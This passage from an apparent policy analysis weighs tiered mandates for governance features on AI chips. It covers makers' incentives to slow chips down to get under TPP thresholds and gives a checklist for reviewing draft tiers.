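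Adding a tier does little to discourage makers from cutting chips back to get below the line. Avoiding the full set of features saves a maker $600 per chip under the high cutoff and $580 under two tiers. Under the earlier assumptions about profit and the cost of a slower version, chips up to 333 TPP above the line are worth cutting back under the high cutoff, compared with 320 under two tiers.

The drawback of the extra tier is that it adds a second boundary, at 1,600 TPP, which the high cutoff doesn't have. A large maker would avoid a $20 feature set by staying below that boundary, but producing a slower version would cost $100, so it should have no reason to move any chips. A small maker that would have to spend $500 per chip on identity and attestation has a much stronger incentive, and might slow down chips planned at up to about 1,870 TPP to get below the boundary.

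The low cutoff has a boundary in the same place, but every maker would save $600 by staying below it. That would make it worthwhile to cut back chips planned at up to about 1,930 TPP, just below Nvidia's L4 at 1,940. The cut-back chips would have no governance features.

### Checks for a reviewer

Someone judging a draft mandate can test its tiers with a list of current products, a spreadsheet and the following questions.

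1. **Which products change treatment if the tier disappears?** Delete the tier on paper and classify every AI chip on sale or announced. If hardly any product changes, or if a later start date for one feature would have the same effect, the tier isn't needed.
2. **What does the extra boundary cost, and how much computing power does it add?** The draft should come with both figures for each feature, separate from the cost of the whole mandate. The reviewer should then double the administrative cost and the migration share to see whether the tier still looks worthwhile.
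3. **Does every chip have exactly one tier?** Two people who work separately from the same data sheets should get the same answer. Chips within 10% of a line deserve particular attention.
4. **Who settles a dispute, and how quickly?** The draft should set a deadline and state which tier's duties apply until the decision. It should also list the permissible grounds for an objection. In the 1990s the State and Commerce departments disagreed about whether human rights concerns could justify one.
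5. **Can the regulator carry out the checks?** Multiply the number of chips by the expected failure rate and the hours needed to follow up each failure, then compare the result with the staff available. For chips going abroad, access for inspectors has to be settled before shipment.
6. **How will the thresholds change?** The draft should name the evidence that justifies a change, and a maker's sales forecast isn't enough. It should also end old checking duties when a product leaves the tier, so that inspectors don't build up a backlog of obsolete chips.
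7. **What can officials add later?** For each tier, the reviewer should list the features that firmware can supply and those that need hardware. If a higher feature might become necessary for mid-range chips, its hardware has to be in the lower tier from the start.
8. **What remains if the government withdraws a tier?** Each tier should be in its own section, with older duties left where they are. The reviewer can strike out the section and read the rest to see whether it still makes sense.
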